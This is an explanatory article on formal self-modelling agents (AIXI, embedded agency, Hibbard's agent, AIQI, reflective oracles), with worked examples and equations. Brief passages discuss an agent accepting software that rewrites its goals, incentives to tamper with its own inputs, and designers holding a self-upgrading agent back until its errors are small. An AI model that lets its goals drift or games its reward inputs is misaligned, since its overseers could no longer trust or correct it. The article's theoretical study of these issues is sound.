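# Self-modelling agents: limited computation, prediction by other agents, and stable goals

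## What is a self-modelling agent, and why would an agent need a model of itself?

A self-modelling agent is a formal agent design whose model of the world includes a model of the agent itself. The design is formal in that equations specify what the agent does in every situation, which lets theorists prove things about it. Some of these designs could not run on any computer. The self-model may cover the agent's estimates of how well its actions will turn out, its own future actions, or its own reasoning. The name comes from Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who proposed a "self-modeling agent" in 2014 and described it at length in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Designs that reason about themselves existed before the name, and new ones appeared as recently as 2025 and 2026.

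Standard decision theory does not give the agent a model of itself. It treats the agent as standing outside the world, sending actions in and getting observations back. This describes a chess program fairly well, but it is inaccurate when the agent has too little computing power to solve its own equations, when something in the world can predict it, or when its goals can change.

### The agent and its environment

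At each time step, the agent sends an action to the environment and receives an observation. The history, written $h$, is the sequence of actions and observations so far, and it is the only information the agent can use to choose its next action. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every history.

Three more ingredients complete the set-up in Hibbard's version. A utility function $u(h)$ scores each history, as it stands, with a number between 0 and 1. A discount $\gamma$, also between 0 and 1, shrinks whatever comes later, so that utility $n$ steps away counts only $\gamma^n$ as much. And an environment model $\rho$ gives the probability of each observation $o$ after history $h$ and action $a$. The value of a history is then its utility plus the discounted value of the best next action:

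$$v(h) = u(h) + \gamma \max_a v(ha), \qquad v(ha) = \sum_o \rho(o \mid ha)\, v(hao)$$

The second equation averages over the environment's possible responses. The two equations alternate, like moves in chess, until time runs out or the discount makes the remaining terms negligible. The agent takes the action with the highest $v(ha)$.

Suppose a prospecting machine has two steps left and two actions, dig and survey. A history has utility 1 if its last observation is ore, and 0 otherwise. A dig on unsurveyed ground finds ore with probability 0.4. A survey yields no ore, but a dig straight after it finds ore with probability 0.9. With $\gamma = 0.9$, digging now has value 0.4 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.4) + 0.6 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.76, and surveying has value 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. So the machine surveys, even though the survey gives no immediate utility. If the machine discounted future utility more heavily,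 with $\gamma$ below 0.8, it would dig instead.

Two steps are easy. With ten actions, ten possible observations and twenty steps, the same recursion has $10^{40}$ histories to visit.

### Mixtures and AIXI

An agent that does not know its environment can hold many hypotheses about it and predict with their weighted average, which is called a mixture. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) defines a mixture in the usual way, as a list of candidate environments with positive prior weights that sum to one. Suppose the ground is either rich (a dig succeeds with probability 0.6) or poor (0.2), and each hypothesis starts with weight one half. The mixture's forecast is then 0.4, the probability used in the example.

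Bayes' rule then multiplies each weight by the probability that its hypothesis gave to what happened, and divides by the mixture's own probability. After a strike the weight of "rich" rises to 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 0.75, and the forecast for the next dig rises to 0.5. After a miss both the weight and the forecast drop to one third. (Digging first still comes out at 0.76, because the two revised forecasts average back to 0.4.)

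Mixtures are attractive because of a classical theorem, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) takes as its starting point. If a mixture gives the true environment positive weight, its forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability one. This holds even if the environment changes over time, but the true environment must be among those in the mixture, a condition known as the grain of truth. That condition is hard to meet when the environment includes other agents who are themselves learning.

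AIXI, the work of the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is the mixture idea without a limit on the list. In the account that Hutter (2003) gave in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the hypotheses are all the programs $q$ for some fixed universal Turing machine $U$, an idealised computer that can run any program. A program of length $\ell(q)$ bits gets prior weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so one that is ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. Utility arrives from outside, as a reward $r$ that comes with each observation. At step $k$, with $m$ the last step that counts, AIXI takes the action

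$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The alternating maxima and sums are the same value recursion as before, without a discount. The last sum takes the place of $\rho$. It adds up the weights of all programs that, when given the agent's actions, print exactly those observations and rewards, so it excludes programs that contradict the history so far.

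Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, explain that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent earns a higher expected reward, averaged over all computable environments with these weights. It can still do badly in any particular environment. Hibbard remarks that many agents would beat AIXI on Earth because they start out knowing something about it, and he advises against riding in a car that AIXI drives.

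No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to try every program to find the ones that match a history, and some programs run forever without printing the next symbol. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell which ones, so the search never ends. Hutter's computable version, AIXI*tl*, does at least as well by his ordering as any other agent with computing time $t$ and program length $l$, but it needs time of order $t \cdot 2^l$, which doubles with every extra bit of allowed length.

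Uncomputability also means that AIXI never considers a world with AIXI in it, and this consequence matters more for self-models. AIXI's mixture contains only computable environments (strictly, a slightly wider class), and AIXI falls outside that class. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game who never suspects that the game is running him. AIXI's calculations assume that its policy is fixed and that nothing in the environment can overwrite it. If two AIXI agents share a world, neither has the true environment in its mixture, so the convergence theorem no longer applies to either.

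### Dualist and embedded agents

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) also opens with the video-game picture. Its player, Alexei, can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game it might be, and he never has to think about himself. The paper calls agents like Alexei and AIXI "dualistic", though the usual noun is "dualist agent". Its other character, Emmy, is an embedded agent, which means that her own computation takes place inside the world she is trying to improve.

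Four things follow for Emmy. She has no fixed input and output channels. She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store even one complete hypothesis about it. She can reason about herself and improve herself. She is also made of the same stuff as everything else, so her parts can break or work against each other. These problems are connected. For instance, Emmy can improve herself because she has parts, and a world much bigger than she is may contain copies of her, which would make it unclear where her outputs end.

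Demski and Garrabrant object to AIXI because it explains good decisions by making the agent vastly bigger than its world, not because it will never run. An embedded agent therefore faces several problems of a different kind, rather than a smaller version of AIXI's problem. They concede that even when the truth is missing from AIXI's list of hypotheses, its predictions stay within a fixed loss of any computable predictor's, though the known guarantees about its actions no longer hold. Genewein and colleagues still regard AIXI as the best-understood upper limit on machine intelligence. They think its two gaps, that it cannot model itself or other agents as capable as it is, can be repaired by extending the theory.

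Self-models are also useful in practice. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that an agent needs a reliable account of how it works if it has to check, repair or upgrade itself. At the time, this applied mostly to distant space probes and robots in lethal environments.

An exact model of the world may be too large for an agent to store, because it would contain an exact model of the agent. That self-model would be as big as the agent, which also has other things to store. Hibbard proposes that an agent with a limited history and limited resources learn only an approximate self-model, which avoids an infinite regress. Other theorists keep the exact model but replace ordinary computation with reflective oracles, devices that answer questions about the output probabilities of programs that may consult the same device.

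### Where a model without the agent goes wrong

The prospecting machine can illustrate all three failures. It still has two steps left and $\gamma = 0.9$. Surveying scores 0.81, so the machine will choose another action only if that action scores higher.

An agent cannot compute what it would compute with more resources. Suppose the machine has a pile of old drilling records that it has no time to analyse. A new action, install, fits a faster processor, which would get through the records before the next step and raise the chance of a strike to 0.95. Installing is then worth 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, more than any other option. But the machine makes its forecasts on the slow processor, and they give an unsurveyed dig a 0.4 chance of a strike whatever hardware is in place by then. It therefore values installing at 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, less than any other option. The recursion accounts for changes in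 the world but not for improvements to the recursion itself. The machine could try to simulate the faster processor, but only on the slow one, and Hibbard notes that the environment keeps changing while an agent computes. It would do better with a record of how its own past choices turned out under different hardware, which is the start of a self-model.

A machine may need a model of itself because other agents may predict it. In the game of matching pennies, two players each lay down a coin, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. Suppose the machine wins when they differ, and models its opponent as a biased coin that shows heads with some probability $p$, estimated from past rounds. It lays whichever side is more likely to differ, and so expects to win with probability at least one half, whatever $p$ is. Now suppose the opponent is a predictor, an agent that forecasts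 another agent's action and acts on the forecast. The predictor has the same record and knows the machine's rule, so it works out which side the machine will lay and lays the same. The machine loses every round. A richer environment model doesn't help much. Hibbard observes that an accurate one would forecast a loss for either side of the coin, so the machine would have no basis for choosing between them. Tossing the coin would win half the rounds, but the reason to toss it is that the machine's own rule is predictable, and its model doesn't include that rule.

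An agent's goals may change when the agent itself changes. Suppose a trader offers the machine half a load of ore, worth 0.5, if it will accept new software that makes it dig for gravel. The machine accepts because the recursion gives the offer a value of 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.86. The 0.4 is the value of the best second action under the machine's present utility function, but a successor will choose that action. A successor is a later version of the agent, or a new agent that it builds to carry on its work. This one will dig for gravel instead of ore, so by the machine's original standard the deal is worth only 0.5, far less than the survey. Everitt and colleagues make the general point that an environment containing the agent may modify the agent's algorithm, and the actions taken may then differ from the ones planned.

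A defender of dualism could handle the last case by treating the new software as a faulty control, so that pressing "dig" now brings up gravel. This works if the machine's model includes which events rewrite its software and how. But that is information about the machine itself, so the model now partly includes the agent.

### What a self-model can describe

The least demanding kind of self-model covers only the agent's own action values. Hibbard's agent learns from its record which actions went with high value and uses this to score the next action, without looking further ahead. AIQI, the agent of *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), also predicts its own action values and picks the action with the highest. Neither agent has to model where these values come from. Hibbard cites a practical example of the basic technique, DeepMind's 2013 system, which learned seven Atari games by estimating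 $v(ha)$ directly, without an environment model, and outperformed the best human players on three of them.

A self-model can also describe the agent's own actions. Self-AIXI, a design from 2023, keeps one mixture over environments and a second over the policies it might itself be running. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that people are in much the same position, since they make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following. Joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter analyse, and the embedded Bayesian agents of Meulemans and colleagues use a single mixture to predict actions and observations together. This lets an agent treat its own action as evidence about the rest of the world, so an agent that cooperates gains some evidence that others built like it will cooperate too. Self-AIXI's separate mixtures rule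 this out, which is why Meulemans and colleagues still count it as detached from its environment.

Causal and evidential decision theory differ on whether an agent should use such evidence. Causal decision theory scores an action by what it would cause, and evidential decision theory by what one would expect on learning that it was taken. If $s$ is a hidden fact that the action $a$ cannot affect, the causal theory weights $s$ by $P(s)$ and the evidential theory by $P(s \mid a)$. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Petting a kitten is pleasant and doesn't cause infection, so the causal theory recommends it. The evidential theory advises against it, because petting is a sign of infection. The evidential theory seems foolish here, but it looks better when two copies of one program play a prisoner's dilemma. Each copy does best by defecting,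 whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The evidential theory recommends cooperation in this case, so two copies that follow it do better than two that follow the causal theory.

The most ambitious self-models describe the agent's own reasoning. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003 searches for proofs about its own program and, in Hibbard's account, switches to a rewritten version only after proving that the rewrite has strictly higher value. Logical inductors use probability instead of proof, assigning degrees of belief to mathematical statements, including some about their own later beliefs. An agent that knows its own program this well may be able to predict its own action, and Demski and Garrabrant show how that can undermine its decision. If the agent is certain that it will take a ten-dollar bill and leave a five, then taking the five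 has probability zero, and the expected utility of taking it is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by requiring the agent's model to give every action some positive probability, even though the agent's policy is deterministic and the model is therefore somewhat wrong about it.

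## How can an agent judge the worth of computing power it does not yet have?

Hibbard's agent judges an upgrade to its computing power by what happened after earlier upgrades. It calculates how well things went after each past action, adds those figures to its history as if it had observed them, and looks for a program that predicts them. Fitting a processor counts as an action, so if the history contains a few upgrades, the program can predict how the next one will turn out.

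### Why forward recursion misprices an upgrade

The prospecting machine undervalued a faster processor because it made all its forecasts on the hardware it already had. Hibbard points out that the recursion also omits other changes to the agent. An upgrade such as a new arm or camera may add to the actions the agent can take and the observations it can receive, but the recursion uses the same lists of possible actions and observations at every future step. It cannot account for damage to the agent, or the benefit of preventing it.

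The agent would see no added value in a more accurate environment model even if the recursion allowed its model $\rho$ to change. It computes all its expectations with its current $\rho$, so the plan it would choose using a better model can look at most as good as the plan it chooses using $\rho$. Hibbard concludes that an agent has to use its history to improve its predictions, because it cannot assess a better model by predicting the future with the old one.

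To judge the worth of a processor it does not yet have, the agent needs to know how often extra computing improves its decisions, and it has to learn this from experience. This is true even if it treats the processor as a measuring instrument whose output is one more observation, like the survey in the prospecting example. The agent could value the survey only because it knew how often surveyed ground yields ore.

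### The design of Hibbard's agent

AIXI considers every program, including programs that never finish. In *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, Hibbard thinks this is unnecessarily broad. According to current physics, the universe holds at most $10^{120}$ bits, so no environment needs a model with unlimited memory. His agent considers only finite stochastic programs. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) defines these as ordinary programs with fixed-size arrays, no recursive functions, and only loops whose length is fixed when they begin. They may also use truly random numbers. Every such program finishes, so the agent can find the best one in a finite time.

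AIXI averages over its programs, but Hibbard's agent picks the single most probable one. If $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that program $q$ produces the observations in history $h$ in response to the actions in it, and $|q|$ is the program's length in bits, the agent's model is

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_{q} P(h \mid q)\, 2^{-|q|}$$

Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. It gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that tosses a fair coin gives them 0.125. If the coin program is one bit shorter, its prior weight is twice as large, and the agent picks it. If the same three observations kept repeating, the first program's better fit would make up for its extra bit after about ninety observations.

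Next, the agent computes a past value for each step $i$ of its record, which now runs to step $t$:

$$ov_t(i) = \frac{\sum_{j=i}^{t} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, u(h_j)}{1-\gamma^{\,t-i+1}}$$

Here $h_j$ is the history after step $j$. The numerator sums the utilities from step $i$ to the present, discounted back to step $i$. The denominator corrects for the record stopping at $t$, so if utility has been steady, the result equals what an infinite sum would give. The agent rounds each result to one of a finite set of numbers.

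The agent then inserts the past values into the history as additional observations, so that each action is followed by what the agent saw and by how well things went from there:

$$h'_t = (a_1,\ o_1,\ ov_t(1),\ \ldots,\ a_t,\ o_t,\ ov_t(t))$$

The agent looks for the most probable program for this enlarged history, $q = \lambda(h'_t)$. To reproduce that history, the program must contain a model of the environment and also some way of computing the agent's values, which is the self-model.

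Finally, the agent asks of each possible next action $a$ what past value the program predicts for it, and takes the action with the highest expectation:

$$v(h_t a) = \sum_{r} r \cdot P\big(ov_t(t+1) = r \mid h'_t a,\ q\big)$$

The agent looks only one action ahead. It accounts for the long run only through the past values, each of which covers many steps. It therefore needs no assumptions about what it will be like later, which is what lets the method handle upgrades.

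*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* gives a more elaborate version. The agent's lists of possible actions and observations can grow between steps, and it translates old records into the new lists. It keeps separate models of the environment and of its own values, because it may choose to act at random and only it knows when it has done so. To score an action, it forecasts the next observation with the environment model and averages the values that the value model predicts for each possible observation. Hibbard notes that the value model could work without observations, but compares this to learning an Atari game from the score alone, without seeing the screen.

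### An upgrade in the record

Suppose the discount is 0.5 and an agent has lived through four steps, with utilities 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6. At step 3 it added memory. The past values change as the record gets longer:

| Step | Utility | Past value after step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.514 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.667 | 0.743 |
| 3 (adds memory) | 0.6 | | 1.2 | 1.2 |
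| 4 | 0.6 | | | 1.2 |

The entry for step 2 after step 4, for instance, is (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.125) = 0.743. For comparison, a steady utility of 0.2 has value 0.4, and a steady utility of 0.6 has value 1.2. The agent can therefore see the upgrade clearly in these values without simulating its future self.

But step 2 gets too much credit. Suppose it brought the same utility as step 1 and had nothing to do with the memory. Its past value is higher only because it came just before the upgrade. If utility stays at 0.6 from then on, that value will rise to 0.8, twice what it would have been without the memory.

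A longer record can correct this. If the agent often takes the action of step 2 without an upgrade following, a program that credits the action will predict badly and lose out to one that doesn't. But upgrades are rare, and a handful of coincidences won't average out. Crediting the action isn't always a mistake, because a past value measures what followed an action, given how the agent went on to behave. If the action regularly leads the agent to buy memory, a high value is accurate. Four steps are also too few to show whether a second memory upgrade would help, since an ordinary action at step 4 has the same value as the upgrade.

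The overlap between the sums creates a subtler problem. The sum for step 1 contains the sum for step 2, so a program that has just produced the past value for step 1 can get the next one by arithmetic, up to rounding, without representing what any action does. It multiplies 0.56 by 0.9375 to undo the scaling, subtracts the utility of 0.2, doubles the remainder and divides by 0.875 to get 0.743. Hibbard's equations don't rule out such a program, and it would fit a long record very well. But it would be useless for the one prediction the agent needs, because the most recent past value contains no later utilities to recover.

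### When utility depends on the model

The example took the utilities as given. Hibbard would rather define utility as a procedure that the agent applies to its learned model of the world (in the book, a procedure for estimating human values). Designers think about outcomes in terms of what is in the world, which a complex agent has to learn for itself. Such a utility function also removes the agent's incentive to tamper with its own inputs to get a good score.

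However, it makes the definition circular, because the past values depend on the utilities, the utilities depend on the model, and the model is the program that best predicts the past values. Hibbard avoids the circle by computing utility from the model of an earlier time step. The program the agent finds at step 4 then has to fit past values that depend on an earlier program, so every quantity depends only on things the agent has already computed.

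The drawback is that the agent scores its actions with an older model of the world. In the book's version, this is the model it had just before taking the action, so it judges an upgrade by what it understood before the upgrade. Since any learned model is approximate, the utility function is too. Hibbard accepts that this could lead the agent to act against its designers' intentions.

### Where the experience comes from

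Hibbard uses chess to argue that an agent can learn value as a function of computing resources. In 2013 Ferreira found an approximate formula relating a chess program's search depth (the number of moves it looks ahead) to its Elo rating (the usual measure of playing strength). The formula predicts how strong a deeper-searching program will be before anyone builds it. Similarly, an agent with enough experience of its own upgrades could predict the effect of an upgrade it has never had.

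Chess is a favourable case, though, because search depth is a single number, the rules never change, and an experimenter can run the same program at as many depths as needed. An agent in the world gets only a few upgrades, of different kinds, while its surroundings change, and it has to hope that the pattern continues beyond the range it has tried.

An agent can add to its own experience by watching other agents. In the simpler version of the design, a single program accounts for both the environment and the agent's values, and shorter programs get more weight. Hibbard infers that the program will tend to account for the agent's improvements and those of other agents in the same way, so that the agent can learn what more memory does by seeing another agent acquire some. The book's version, which uses two separate models, loses at least part of this advantage.

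An agent that always takes the action with the highest predicted value may never try an upgrade in the first place. Hibbard deals with this in a three-stage architecture:

1. A first agent only observes. Safe surrogate agents act in its place until its model of the environment is accurate enough.
2. The self-modelling agent takes over, but its designers force various self-improvements on it so that it can learn how they affect its values. They also force it to act at random, to suffer damage and to protect itself.
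3. The agent chooses all its actions freely, including upgrades.

Forcing upgrades on the agent gives it the data it lacks, but the designers have to choose those upgrades. If they give it more memory, it will learn about having more memory. For a kind of hardware that nobody thought of during training, it can only extrapolate from its model.

### Space-time embedded intelligence

Another approach is to make the agent's hardware part of the environment from the start. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, do this in two moves. They first let the agent share its memory with the environment, and then let the environment perform all of the agent's computations. At each time step the environment computes the next agent, which may be the same program, an improved one or a damaged one. Separate actions and observations disappear, and the history becomes a sequence of agents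 $\pi_1, \pi_2, \ldots, \pi_t$, written $\pi_{1:t}$, with value

$$v(\pi_{1:t}) = \sum_{\pi_{t+1}} \rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid \pi_{1:t})\,\big[\gamma_{t+1}\, u(\pi_{1:t+1}) + v(\pi_{1:t+1})\big]$$

Unlike the usual recursion, this one has no maximum, because the only choice is which program to install at the beginning. The best agent is the program with the highest value among those short enough for the initial hardware.

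In this framework, an agent with more memory is just one of the agents that may come next, so an upgrade is worth whatever utility follows from it. The framework assumes so little that it can describe any way of embedding an agent in a world. But it needs the probability $\rho$ that the world will turn one agent into another, and Orseau and Ring write, in a passage Hibbard quotes, that "we greatly lack insight into" it. Hibbard calls the framework elegant but objects that it gives no method for computing $\rho$. The framework makes no assumptions about what an agent observes, so the agent has nothing to learn $\rho$ from.

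The objection is fair if one wants a design to build, but it is weaker against a definition. Orseau and Ring present their work as a measure of intelligence, and a measure can be correct even if nobody can calculate it. Theirs combines Shane Legg's measure, which averages an agent's performance over many environments, with Stuart Russell's bounded optimality, where the goal is to find the best program that a given machine can run.

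Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares found a different problem in a version of the framework based on formal logic. One simple way of letting the agent reason about its future versions allows it to put off an important task forever, according to *New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

### The cost of Hibbard's design

Hibbard gives a way to compute his agent's probabilities, but the resources needed to find the most probable program grow exponentially with the length of the history. If the work doubled every ten steps, for example, a thousand steps would multiply it by $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. The exact agent can therefore assess an upgrade in principle, but if it is short of computing power, it would need far more before it could finish the assessment.

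Hibbard says that any real version must approximate, and suggests using deep learning and supplying the programming language with ready-made functions for known physics, chemistry, economics and so on. A call to such a function adds to a program's length but the function's definition does not, so the agent favours programs that use it. He would also include pieces of the forward recursion as hints that the search for a program may use or ignore.

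In the MIRI interview *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard compares his agent to DeepMind's Atari player, which uses only the current game screen, whereas his agent uses its whole history. The Atari player's success is good evidence that an agent can act well on learned values alone, but weak evidence that it can judge upgrades to its computing power, because none of the player's actions could change the computer it ran on.

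There is also no proof that the agent's predictions will become accurate. In a finite universe, some finite program generates the enlarged history, and the agent's model might in theory converge to it. But that program has more states than there are Planck times (the smallest unit of time in physics, about $10^{-43}$ seconds) in a trillion years, and Hibbard concludes that any convergence would be too slow to matter. He proposes that designers estimate the agent's errors and keep it from acting until the estimates fall below a set threshold. This seems sensible for ordinary actions but offers less protection for a large upgrade, because the estimates would be made before the agent had run on anything like the new hardware.

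### AIQI, a value predictor with a guarantee

A more recent agent, AIQI, does come with a proof. Yegon Kim and Juho Lee of KAIST in Seoul introduced it in February 2026, in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. It is the first agent without an environment model that has been proved to behave near-optimally in the long run across general environments. Like Hibbard's agent, it inserts measures of past success into its history and learns to predict the next one. Kim and Lee name Self-AIXI as their inspiration and do not cite Hibbard, so they seem to have reached the same idea independently.

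AIQI measures success by the return, the discounted sum of rewards over a fixed horizon of $H$ steps, rounded down to one of $M$ levels. An agent does not know the return for its latest action until $H$ steps have passed. AIQI therefore keeps $N$ predictors, where $N$ is at least $H$, and inserts returns into each predictor's record only at every $N$th step. Each predictor covers a different position in the cycle. Suppose $H$ is 4 and $N$ is 6. At step 20, AIQI uses the predictor whose record contains returns for steps 2, 8 and 14. The return for step 14 depends on the rewards of steps 14 to 17, which have all arrived. At step 21, AIQI uses the predictor with returns for steps 3, 9 and 15.

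This avoids both oddities in the table of past values above. AIQI never has to revise a return it has inserted, and the returns in any one record do not overlap, so a predictor can't calculate one from another.

AIQI also explores, ignoring its predictions with a small probability $\tau$ and picking an action at random instead. Tor Lattimore and Hutter had proved that no deterministic policy, including AIXI's, can meet the standard that Kim and Lee aim for if the permitted shortfall is below one quarter. Unlike the forced upgrades in Hibbard's second stage, which are also a form of exploration, AIQI's exploration never ends.

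The theorem covers any class of environments and any permitted shortfall $\varepsilon$. From some point on, with probability one, AIQI's value stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value, provided that

- the exploration rate $\tau$ is at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$,
- the number of levels $M$ is at least $10/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))$,
- the horizon $H$ is long enough that rewards beyond it make up at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$ of the total weight,
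- the period $N$ is at least $H + \log_\gamma(\varepsilon/5)$, and
- the predictors have a grain of truth, so that each mixture includes the true probabilities of AIQI's own returns.

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, AIQI may act at random at most once in a thousand steps on average. It needs 1,000 levels, a horizon of 66 steps and 104 separate predictors. The gap between $H$ and $N$ is needed because the proof must bound prediction errors along imagined futures as well as the actual one.

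The theorem doesn't specify when "from some point on" begins. It also assumes predictors that apply Bayes' rule perfectly, however much computation that takes. An agent with such predictors has no use for a faster processor, so the theorem doesn't show that AIQI would value one correctly.

Another of Kim and Lee's theorems, about an AIQI that learns from a record of someone else's behaviour, bears more directly on upgrades. In their counterexample, the agent repeatedly plays a game of $H$ moves in which one move is always correct. It gets a reward of 1 for playing that move throughout, 0 for opening with it and later departing from it, and a small reward, say 0.3, for any other opening. The record comes from a player who, after opening correctly, plays all the remaining moves correctly in only 15% of games. The correct opening therefore has an average reward of 0.15 in the record, while the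 other openings have 0.3, so AIQI avoids the correct opening except in its rare random moves. AIXI would learn the rules of the game from the same record, and so would learn to open correctly.

Like that opening move, computing power often helps only if the agent then uses it well. If Hibbard's agent handles its forced upgrades clumsily, it will learn from its record to expect little from upgrades. The theorem doesn't apply directly, because the agent keeps learning once it is free to choose. But an agent that expects little from upgrades and doesn't explore may never collect the evidence that would change its predictions.

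Kim and Lee also tested a version of AIQI that runs on an ordinary computer. Its predictor, context tree weighting, forecasts each bit from the bits just before it, averaging over many context lengths. They compared this version with the planning agent of *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation*, which models the environment with the same kind of predictor and runs up to 200 simulations of possible futures per decision. The comparison used three tasks, with eight runs of each: rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who repeats rock after winning with it, a poker game with three cards, and finding a goal on a four-by-four grid. AIQI ran for 100,000 steps, and the planning agent for 10,000 to keep the running time manageable.

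In all three tasks AIQI earned more reward than the planning agent for the same computing time. It decides much faster because it doesn't simulate anything. The planning agent can reach optimal play, but only with orders of magnitude more computing. This favours predicting values directly when an agent has limited resources. However, the theorem does not cover these experiments. They set $N$ equal to $H$, which the theorem does not allow, and two of the tasks used nine levels of return, while the theorem always requires more than ten.

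### Agents whose limits come from the environment

The definitions of Hibbard's agent and AIQI do not limit the agent's computing power. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) derives such a limit from the fact that the environment computes the agent. Its example of such an environment is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. The grid is infinite and can carry out any computation, so some finite patch of cells can act as an agent, and other cells can serve as its inputs and outputs.

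A finite patch has a finite number of states, which limits what the agent can remember and compute. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that no such agent can produce every pattern of behaviour. For example, it cannot produce a cycle longer than its number of states. No upgrade removes the limit, because the improved agent is still a finite patch of an infinite grid. The agent may also run slower than its world, since one step of its computation can take many steps of the grid.

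To measure what an agent can do with its capacity, they define interactivity. Write $b$ for the agent's behaviour, meaning its inputs and outputs, and $K(x)$ for the length of the shortest program that prints $x$. The interactivity of the next $T$ steps is

$$I_T = K(b_{\text{future}}) - K(b_{\text{future}} \mid b_{\text{past}})$$

where the last term is the length of the shortest program that prints the future behaviour when it has the past behaviour as input. An agent that repeats itself scores low because its behaviour is simple. An agent that tosses coins scores low because its past doesn't help to predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but that the past makes predictable.

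They prove that the highest interactivity an agent of capacity $C$ can reach lies between $\alpha C$ and $C$, up to a constant, for some fraction $\alpha$ below one. The upper bound rests on the claim that an automaton's behaviour cannot be more complex than the automaton. The claim is most convincing for an agent that observes only its own actions, since otherwise part of the behaviour comes from the environment. For the lower bound, they construct an agent that uses a fraction $\alpha$ of its capacity to simulate a smaller agent and the rest to store its history. The larger agent goes through all the smaller agent's possible futures and picks the output that leads to the best one. The simulated agent has to be smaller than the agent simulating it, which is also why an agent cannot simulate its own upgrade.

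More capacity is therefore always worth having for an agent that seeks interactivity, and the bounds show roughly how much it is worth. A second theorem shows that such an agent does worse if it stops learning. The practical measure behind that theorem uses prediction error in place of program length, which no computer can calculate in general. The agent's score is the errors of a frozen copy of its predictor minus the errors of a copy that keeps learning. If the predictor stops learning, the two are equal and the score is zero. If only the agent's policy stops changing, the predictor can eventually learn to predict the agent's behaviour, and the score falls.

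Lewandowski and colleagues used this measure to train agents that observed only their own actions. Agents whose policy was a deep linear network, a stack of layers without the usual nonlinear steps between them, sustained their interactivity. Adding layers raised it a lot, and widening them raised it slightly. Agents with standard nonlinear networks collapsed and produced actions with no predictable structure. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that an unstable training method may explain part of this difference. The agents planned ten steps ahead, and their networks had at most four layers.

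They also speculate that an agent able to sustain a given level of interactivity can learn any behaviour of equal or lower interactivity, including behaviour that earns the most reward. If so, an agent could use its interactivity to gauge which rewarding behaviours an upgrade would let it learn. Their experiments did not test this, because they included no external task or reward.

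## Can an agent hold a correct model of itself without contradiction?

An agent can hold a correct model of itself if the model predicts probabilities instead of definite actions. The known constructions use a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs' output probabilities. No computer can run a reflective oracle, but theorists have proved that such oracles exist and that a program can approximate one. Reflective oracles also let several agents hold correct models of one another, which game theorists had good reason to think impossible.

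### The program that does the opposite

Suppose a program called Predict reads the text of any other program and prints what that program will output, 0 or 1. Someone can then write a program called Contrary, which runs Predict on Contrary's own text and outputs the opposite of what Predict prints. (The logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can obtain its own text.) Predict is therefore wrong about Contrary, so a program like Predict cannot exist. Logicians call this a diagonal argument.

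A faster computer would not help, because the argument does not depend on speed. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out in *Reflective Oracles* that a more powerful kind of machine would not help either. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will ever finish. A machine with a halting oracle can predict every ordinary program, but it cannot in general predict another machine that also has one.

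Two agents that try to predict each other have the same difficulty. If each runs the other's program, neither finishes. Classical game theory avoids this by letting players choose probabilities, but it treats players as special objects that the game's description must list. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted to treat them as ordinary parts of the world, like rocks or clouds.

### What a reflective oracle answers

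A query to a reflective oracle has three parts: a machine $T$, an input $x$ and a rational number $p$ between 0 and 1. The machine may toss coins and may consult the oracle itself. The query asks whether $T$ outputs 1 on input $x$ with probability greater than $p$. Write $\lambda(1 \mid x)$ and $\lambda(0 \mid x)$ for the probabilities that $T$, running with this oracle, outputs 1 and 0. The oracle is reflective if, for every query,

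- it answers yes with certainty whenever $\lambda(1 \mid x) > p$, and
- it answers no with certainty whenever $\lambda(0 \mid x) > 1 - p$.

If $T$ always finishes, the only remaining case is that $T$ outputs 1 with probability exactly $p$. The oracle may then answer at random, with any probability of a yes.

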